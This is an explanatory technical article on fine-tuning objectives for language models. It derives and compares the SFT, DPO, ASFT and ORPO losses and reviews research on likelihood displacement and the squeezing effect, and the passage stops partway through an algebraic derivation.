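# Supervised fine-tuning objectives for language model alignment using absolute likelihood

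## What are supervised fine-tuning, preference data and direct preference optimisation?

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on example answers. This training minimises a number called the loss, and the choice of loss determines what the model learns from each example. Some losses raise or lower the probability of each answer separately. In *ASFT*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) called this optimising the absolute likelihood of an answer, and named their version Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT). They contrasted it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains only on the gap between the model's scores for a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

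Wang and colleagues reported that ASFT beat DPO on standard tests. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) later compared eight losses using the same training procedure. On models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they found that losses that compare the two answers did better, and that ASFT did worse than DPO.

### The probability of an answer

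A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

```
π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) × π(t₂|x, t₁) × π(t₃|x, t₁, t₂) × …
```

The symbol π stands for the model, which this literature also calls the policy. The subscript θ in π_θ marks the copy whose weights change during training.

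The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.4, has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and keep the numbers in a range that computers handle well. The natural logarithm of 0.4 is about −0.916, so the log-probability of this answer is about −91.6.

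Length still distorts comparisons of log-probability. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.4 has a log-probability of about −91.6. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a much lower log-probability, about −138.6, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for length. Exponentiating the result gives the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This is 0.4 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second.

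This normalised quantity often makes training more stable, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues, but it is no longer a strict probability, because its values over all possible answers do not sum to one. They list the original DPO as using the plain log-probability, and the original ASFT and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning, as using the normalised one. Normalisation matters most for a loss that contains 1 − p, as ASFT's does. If p is 10⁻⁴⁰, then 1 − p equals 1 at any numerical precision used in training, so lowering p further does not change that part of the loss.

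### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only prompts and good answers to them. Its loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the answer:

```
L_SFT = −log π_θ(y|x)
```

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The 100-token answer above has a loss of 91.6, or 0.916 per token, which falls as the model gives the answer's tokens more probability. The SFT loss is already a loss on absolute likelihood because it scores each answer without comparing it to another.

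*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) was motivated by the limits of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Maximising likelihood does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every human answer in the data, including the poor ones. SFT also offers no way to use answers known to be bad.

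### Preference pairs and the reward-model route

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). A person, or increasingly another model, chooses between the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The label records only which answer was preferred, so the chosen answer may be excellent or just less bad than the other.

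To learn from such labels, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate competitors from the results of their matches. Each answer has a hidden numerical reward r, and the probability that a judge picks answer 1 over answer 2 depends on the difference:

```
P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)
```

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 about 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so preference data can't determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt.

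Before DPO, the usual way to improve a model using preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon and colleagues started with a model fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer, using the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). They then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write summaries with higher predicted rewards. They subtracted a penalty from each reward for diverging from the fine-tuned starting model, partly because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*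 (2022) applied the same method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT.

### From reinforcement learning to the DPO loss

RLHF takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, as it involves training several models and sampling new text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, minimising a single loss on the preference pairs leads to the same optimum as RLHF. Lambert works through the four steps of the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

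The first is to write down the goal of the reinforcement learning stage. It asks for a model π whose answers earn a high reward r while π stays close to a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model:

```
maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

E denotes the average over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and here it equals the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The factor β sets how strongly the objective penalises π for diverging from π_ref.

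Next comes the solution. Dividing by β and switching signs turns the problem into minimising the average of

```
log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]
```

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values over all answers do not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is

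```
π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)
```

The ideal model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by about 2.7 relative to the others. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A small β therefore lets the ideal model differ greatly from the reference model.

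This formula is useless for direct computation, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. The third step runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

```
r(x, y) = β · log [ π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)
```

Apart from the Z(x) term, the reward of an answer is now a log-ratio that measures how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model.

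The last step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Replacing the ideal model with the one in training, and taking the negative log-probability of the observed choice, yields the DPO loss:

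```
L_DPO = −log σ( β · log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)]
              − β · log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )
```

The DPO loss takes a few lines of code and uses four log-probabilities per pair, one for each answer under each model. When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes towards a higher log-probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The push is stronger the more the current scores favour the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

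The equivalence with RLHF holds only to the extent that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derived the optimum of the DPO loss without that assumption, for chosen and rejected answers drawn independently of each other. The optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by a ratio raised to the power 1/β. This ratio is how often the answer appears among chosen answers divided by how often it appears among rejected ones. On this account, the reward DPO learns is a property of the dataset and need not match what an RLHF reward model would have learned.

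### Absolute and relative likelihood

The cancellation that makes DPO practical also fixes what its loss can register. Write s_w and s_l for the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, whatever the scoring rule. A pairwise objective depends only on the difference s_w − s_l, as DPO's −log σ(s_w − s_l) does. A pointwise objective adds a separate term for each answer, for example −log σ(s_w) for the chosen one and −log σ(−s_l) for the rejected one. Three pairs of scores with the same gap show the difference:

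| Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| −5 | −7 | 2 | 0.13 | 5.01 |

The pairwise loss is the same in every row, while the pointwise loss rises as the chosen answer's score falls, even though the rejected answer's score falls too. The DPO loss can therefore improve while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

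Wang and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of likelihood. Relative likelihood is the gap between the model's log-probabilities, or scores computed from them, for two answers to the same prompt. Absolute likelihood is the probability of one answer on its own. ASFT has one term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer and another that rewards a low probability for the rejected answer. Each term depends on only one of the two answers.

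"Absolute" describes the loss, not the data. ASFT trains on the same triples of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer as DPO. Someone still had to compare the two answers to label them, so a mediocre answer can be "chosen" because the other was worse. The comparison only determines which term of the loss each answer enters.

The distinction between pointwise and pairwise methods does not exactly match the one between absolute and relative likelihood. Some pointwise methods, such as noise contrastive alignment (NCA), treat each answer separately but, like DPO, score it by its log-ratio to a reference model rather than by its probability alone. ORPO has a pairwise preference term but adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer, which depends on absolute likelihood. Gorbatovski and colleagues class it as pairwise because of its preference term.

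### Training data and benchmarks

Four datasets recur in the experiments on these methods.

- **UltraFeedback**, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, holds 63,967 instructions with four answers each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and researchers build preference pairs from the scores.
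- **UltraChat**, from *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), is a collection of over a million multi-turn conversations without preference labels. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 208,000 of them for SFT.
- **HH-RLHF** (the letters HH stand for "helpful and harmless") comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, picking the more helpful one in one half of the project and the more harmful one in the other.
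- **Reddit TL;DR** is the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, with 123,169 filtered posts and 64,832 human comparisons of summaries.

The benchmarks that score the finished models all use another language model as judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a small set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics. MT-Bench separates similar models poorly. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 leading models and found that MT-Bench gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of model pairs.

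Their own benchmark, Arena-Hard, scored 87.4%. It uses 500 difficult prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. The judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer twice, swapping the order the second time.

AlpacaEval 2 works in a similar way, with 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Its raw win rate, the average probability that the judge picks the tested model's answer, rises with answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that one GPT-4 model scored from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that separates the effects of the model, the instruction and the difference in length on the judge's choices, then set the length effect to zero. This narrowed the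 same model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Most later comparisons report this length-controlled win rate.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. They also saw signs that GPT-4 favoured its own answers, though their data could not confirm this. This possible bias matters for any experiment that trains on UltraFeedback and tests on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. GPT-4 supplies the training labels and a closely related model often grades the answers, so a high win rate partly reflects how well a method has fitted the model to GPT-4's preferences.

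## Why can DPO make preferred answers less likely?

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Take a chosen answer with a log-probability of −100 and a rejected answer at −110, and suppose the reference model gives them −102 and −108. With a temperature β of 0.1, the quantity inside the sigmoid is

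```
0.1 × (−100 + 102) − 0.1 × (−110 + 108) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4
```

and the loss is −log σ(0.4), about 0.513. Now let both log-probabilities fall by 50:

```
0.1 × (−150 + 102) − 0.1 × (−160 + 108) = −4.8 + 5.2 = 0.4
```

The loss is still 0.513, although the chosen answer is now about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable. Any other shared shift cancels in the same way, since adding a constant c to both log-probabilities adds βc to both scores. The loss therefore constrains the difference between the two log-probabilities but not their absolute values, a property that *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls likelihood underdetermination.

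The gradient does not correct the drop in likelihood either. It pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal strength, which in this example is 0.1 × σ(−0.4), or about 0.04, both before and after the drop. Once the gap has grown enough for the quantity inside the sigmoid to reach 5, the factor σ(−5) is below 0.01, so the gradient does almost nothing to restore probability the chosen answer has already lost.

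The derivation of DPO began with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, but the resulting loss gives a weaker guarantee against such drift than that penalty suggests. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proved that the same loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, so moving probability to any other answer is not penalized. The penalty on each dataset answer is proportional to t log t, where t is its probability divided by its reference probability, and this is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. As long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best model for this second problem cuts every dataset answer, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its reference probability.

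### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss allows the probability of chosen answers to fall, but does not necessarily cause it to fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) investigated the cause and named the phenomenon likelihood displacement, which it defines as training that lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. A model's probabilities sum to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected answers lose must go to other answers. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

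Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long answers or the preceding fine-tuning stage. To rule out most of these causes, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

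| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
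| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went mainly to harmless variants of the chosen token, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues saw the same behaviour in models trained without the fine-tuning stage, and with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss.

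One explanation starts from how a language model computes token probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. To widen the gap between a chosen and a rejected token, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points the same way.

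An invented two-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can raise the score of "Yes". The first coordinate represents negation and the second emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but the subtraction cancels most of what the two words have in common and leaves a direction that points towards "Yes".

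For answers of many tokens, the hidden embeddings along each answer matter as well. Razin and colleagues condensed their analysis into a number for each preference pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

```
CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²
```

H_w is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the chosen answer, H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's likelihood.

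They tested the prediction by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, taking groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and training a model with DPO on each group. In all three models, the chosen answers' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested in the paper that introduced the variant DPO-Positive, did not predict the falls. This test matters more than the theory, because the theory describes only the change at a single instant of training and assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely.

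### When training to refuse makes a model comply

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

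DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training data favoured helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this. Training only on pairs of two refusals produced the drop, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

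"Unintentional Unalignment" kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after normalising the scores for length because longer rejected answers tend to score higher. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers, with all the data, also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The comparison gives some support to losses that maintain the chosen answer's absolute likelihood, but it also suggests that much of the problem comes from pairs whose two answers are too similar.

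### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the fall by what softmax does when training pushes a rejected answer down. Consider a single token position, and write z for a token's score and π for its probability. A gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of the rejected token l changes the scores as follows:

```
rejected token:     z_l → z_l − η(1 − π_l)
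every other token:  z_i → z_i + η π_i
```

Each of the other tokens gains score in proportion to the probability it already has. The most probable one gains most, and after softmax rescales everything to sum to one, tokens that gained little can end up with less than before. With four tokens and η = 1, the outcome depends heavily on which token training rejects:

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
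|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees almost no probability, yet B loses nearly a third of its probability to A. Pushing down the likely token A raises the probability of all the others. If B were the chosen token, DPO's upward push on it would have to overcome its loss in the first case and would add to its gain in the second. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration of probability on the most likely token the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the rejected option always loses probability and the most probable other option always gains it, but they describe what happens to the remaining options only as a tendency.

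The answers in a preference dataset often come from people or other models, so a rejected answer may already be improbable under the model when training starts. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO then makes it even less probable, which strengthens the squeeze as training continues.

To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of the two answers, paraphrases of them, answers to other questions, and random sentences. All of these fell during DPO. But the summed log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than supervised fine-tuning had raised that of the chosen answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also reports that chosen and rejected answers both became less likely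 in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, while probability concentrated on the model's most confident outputs. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

One counterintuitive remedy is to fine-tune on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before starting DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer improbable when DPO lowers their likelihood. With ChatGPT as judge, the model with this extra training won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary one before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%.

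Researchers dispute how much of a whole training run the squeezing effect explains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object that the analysis covers one update, whereas in DPO the upward and downward pushes interact over thousands. Using checkpoints saved during training, they measured whether each push was moving the model towards the answers it gave once fully trained. For prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the upward push, and the downward push made no clear contribution. For prompts from another dataset, the downward push moved the model away from the final answers early on and towards them later. Removing it during the early phase lowered the win rate, so it seems to restrain the model usefully at that stage. These results don't settle whether squeezing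 lowers the chosen answers' probability, but they are evidence against it being the main influence on what a DPO-trained model writes.

Other papers propose different causes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that an answer gains probability only if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the current model implies. A good answer that the model already overrates can therefore lose probability. *ECHO* (2026) traces the collapse of a model's vocabulary during preference training to an offset in its final hidden state, and argues that squeezing and displacement are symptoms of this offset. Guo and colleagues also list an argument that DPO changes the probabilities of the two answers at different rates.

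### When displacement does harm

DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, which suggests to Razin and colleagues that displacement is often benign in that setting. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily shift to another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the small number of correct answers in mathematics and reasoning as a reason for concern about displacement, and cites several papers that found DPO degrading performance on such tasks.

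A moderate fall in the likelihood of preferred answers may even help. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a third loss at various settings. Throughout training, they compared the log-probability of chosen answers with the quality of the models' own answers, as judged by a reward model. The best results often came at intermediate likelihoods, rather than where chosen answers were most probable and rejected ones least probable. Models with somewhat lower likelihoods wrote more varied text and did better on new prompts, but quality declined when likelihoods fell too far.

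Shi and colleagues found that early in DPO and IPO training, the model spreads its probability more evenly over its ten most likely next tokens. When this trend reverses and the model concentrates on a few tokens again, quality often begins to fall at about the same time. On two sets of trivia-style questions testing factual recall, however, models that gave chosen answers a higher likelihood scored better. These findings are all correlations across training runs, so likelihood itself may not have caused the changes in quality.

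The length of training matters too. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit TL;DR summaries and compared DPO with SquaredPO, a loss they designed to resist displacement. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to the starting model's.

| Epochs of training | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

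After one epoch, many chosen answers had lost probability under DPO, and the fall was larger than under SquaredPO. The two models were still about equally good, both in this experiment and on AlpacaEval 2, where they scored 29.6% and 29.2%. With further training, DPO deteriorated badly. Of the chosen answers that had lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The experiment does not show that displacement caused the decline, because SquaredPO also keeps the model closer to its starting point in general. SquaredPO's win rates were near 50%, so it avoided damage but did not make the summaries much better.

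A model can lose abilities even if the chosen answers stay probable. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a length-normalised DPO loss plus an SFT term on the chosen answers. The likelihood of the chosen answers stayed roughly level, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. In tests on company filings, accuracy barely changed at extracting fields from a text, fell by 3.5 points at writing structured tool calls, and fell by 30 points at sorting requests into five categories. The preference data contained no examples of either sorting or extraction, so a lack of examples alone does not explain the loss in sorting. Yuan did not train a model without the SFT term for comparison, so the cause remains unknown, but a fall in the likelihood of the chosen answers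 cannot fully explain the loss.

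## How does Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning score each answer on its own?

ASFT uses the model's probability for an answer as that answer's score. Its loss simplifies to the ordinary SFT loss plus a penalty on the rejected answer. Below, p_w and p_l are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, length-normalised unless stated otherwise.

### From probabilities to a loss

Wang and colleagues begin by rewriting the probability in a form that resembles DPO. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds f are the logarithm of that. The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into the probability:

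```
σ(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p) = p
```

For p = 0.4, the odds are 0.667, the log-odds are −0.405, and σ(−0.405) is 0.4 again.

Training should make p_w high and p_l low. A low p_l is the same as a high 1 − p_l, which equals σ(−f_l). Taking the negative logarithm of each quantity and adding the two gives the alignment term:

```
L_align = −log σ(f_w) − log σ(−f_l)
```

DPO puts the difference between two scores inside one sigmoid, whereas here each answer has a sigmoid to itself.

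The logarithm changes the objective slightly. Wang and colleagues first state the goal as a high average of σ(f_w) and a low average of σ(f_l) over the dataset. They then switch to negative logarithms for numerical stability and to penalise wrong predictions. Suppose two chosen answers have probabilities of 0.5 each, or 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5 either way, but the average negative logarithm is 0.69 for the equal pair and 1.20 for the unequal pair. The logarithmic loss therefore discourages the model from giving any chosen answer a very low probability.

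The last step adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with the weight λ on the alignment term:

```
L_ASFT = −log p_w + λ · L_align
```

Wang and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and found that values from 0.1 to 0.5 generally worked. No term involves a reference model, so training needs only one copy of the model in memory.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a different method with the same acronym (ASFT), weights each token's SFT loss by the token's own probability and adds a penalty for drifting from a frozen model. It needs no rejected answers. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it on a model with 744 billion parameters.

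### The log-odds cancel

Since σ(f_w) is just p_w and σ(−f_l) is just 1 − p_l, the log-odds disappear from the loss:

```
L_align = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l)
L_ASFT  = −(1 + λ) log p_w − λ log(1 − p_l)
```

Wang and colleagues derive the first line in an appendix, as a step towards the gradients. Gorbatovski and colleagues derive both lines and point out that the alignment term already contains the SFT loss, so adding it separately may be redundant.

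With λ = 0.1, the chosen answer's term has a weight of 1.1 and the rejected answer's term a weight of 0.1. Dividing the whole loss by 1 + λ does not change where its minimum lies, and leaves

```
−log p_w − [λ / (1 + λ)] · log(1 − p_l)
```

The Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning loss amounts to SFT plus a penalty on the rejected answer. The penalty is multiplied by about 0.09 when λ = 0.1, 0.33 when λ = 0.5 and 0.5 when λ = 1. This factor is below 1 for every λ, so the penalty always has less weight than the SFT term.

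The sigmoid and the log-odds cancel only in the original loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the log-odds by a temperature β, so the sigmoid no longer returns the probability. With β = 0.1, an answer with p = 0.4 scores about 0.49.

### A classifier's loss

The simplified alignment term is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a classifier to sort examples into two classes. For an example with label z, either 1 or 0, and a predicted probability p that the label is 1, the loss is

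```
L_BCE = −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p)
```

L_align is the sum of two losses, one for the chosen answer, labelled 1, and one for the rejected answer, labelled 0. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe it as the simplest loss in this family.

A spam filter estimates the probability that a message is spam, so it can give every spam message a value near 1. In ASFT, p measures how likely the model is to write the answer, not how likely the answer is to be good. The plain probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so two equally good answers cannot both have probabilities above 0.5.

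Length normalisation loosens this constraint. If two 100-token answers differ only in their first token and each has a plain probability of 0.5, their normalised probabilities are both 0.5 raised to the power 1/100, or about 0.993. But a normalised probability can reach 1 only if the model gives every token a probability of 1.

### Where unlikelihood training came from

The penalty −log(1 − p) is older than preference training. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop language models from writing dull, repetitive text. When the paper's baseline model continued a passage by always picking the most probable token, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of tokens) it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Its next-token predictions also used about 40% fewer distinct tokens than the real text.

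They blamed the likelihood objective itself and added a second term, which they called unlikelihood. At each position t, the loss is

```
−log p(correct token) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))
```

The sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens c, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The unwanted tokens were those that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token. Penalizing them makes wrong repetitions less likely and discourages very common words, which tend to have appeared already.

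A second version had the model write its own continuations, then penalised each token that was part of a repeated n-gram. Fine-tuning with this version greatly reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates. Both versions reduced repetition and left the model about as good at predicting real text.

ASFT combines likelihood on the chosen answer with unlikelihood on the rejected one. Welleck and colleagues' original unlikelihood method, which Wang and colleagues do not cite, penalized particular tokens picked out as mistakes. ASFT penalizes the whole rejected answer, including the many acceptable words it usually contains.

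The two penalties also respond differently to uneven probabilities. If a rejected answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, penalising them separately gives −log(0.1) − log(0.9), about 2.41, almost all of it from the token with probability 0.9. The length-normalised probability of the answer is 0.3, and the penalty on that is only 0.36. One improbable token can thus remove much of ASFT's penalty on a rejected answer, even if the model assigns high probability to the rest.

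### The ORPO loss

ORPO came out six months before ASFT and uses the same log-odds, but it compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) began *ORPO* with a problem in SFT. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, the rejected answers became more probable too, and some ended up more probable than the chosen ones. SFT had taught the model the general style of the dialogues without teaching it which replies people disliked.

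Citing the success of unlikelihood training, they added a penalty to the SFT loss:

```
L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ · log σ(f_w − f_l)
```

The difference f_w − f_l is the logarithm of the odds ratio, the chosen answer's odds divided by the rejected answer's. Hong and colleagues average the log-probability over tokens in their loss, so their interpretation of odds of k, that the model is k times more likely to write the answer than not to write it, is not literally true. For example, a 100-token answer with a normalised probability of 0.4 has odds of 0.67, but the real chance that the model writes exactly that answer is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

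Hong and colleagues chose odds over probabilities to avoid suppressing rejected answers too strongly. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 0.8 and training aims for a gap of 2 between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. If the scores are log-probabilities, the rejected answer's probability must fall to 0.11, but if they are log-odds, it only has to fall to 0.35. They argue that this milder contrast suits a method that runs alongside SFT, when the model is still learning the style of the data. The advantage depends on the probabilities being fairly high. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.08, the rejected answer must fall to about 0.011 with log-probabilities and 0.012 with log-odds.

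### How ORPO and ASFT are related

A few lines of algebra connect the two alignment terms. Expanding ORPO's sigmoid gives

```
−log σ(f_w − f_l) = log(1 + exp(f_l − f_w))
                  = log(1 + p_l(1 − p_w) / [p_w(1 − p_l)])
                  = log(q / [p_w(1 − p_l)])
                  = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log q

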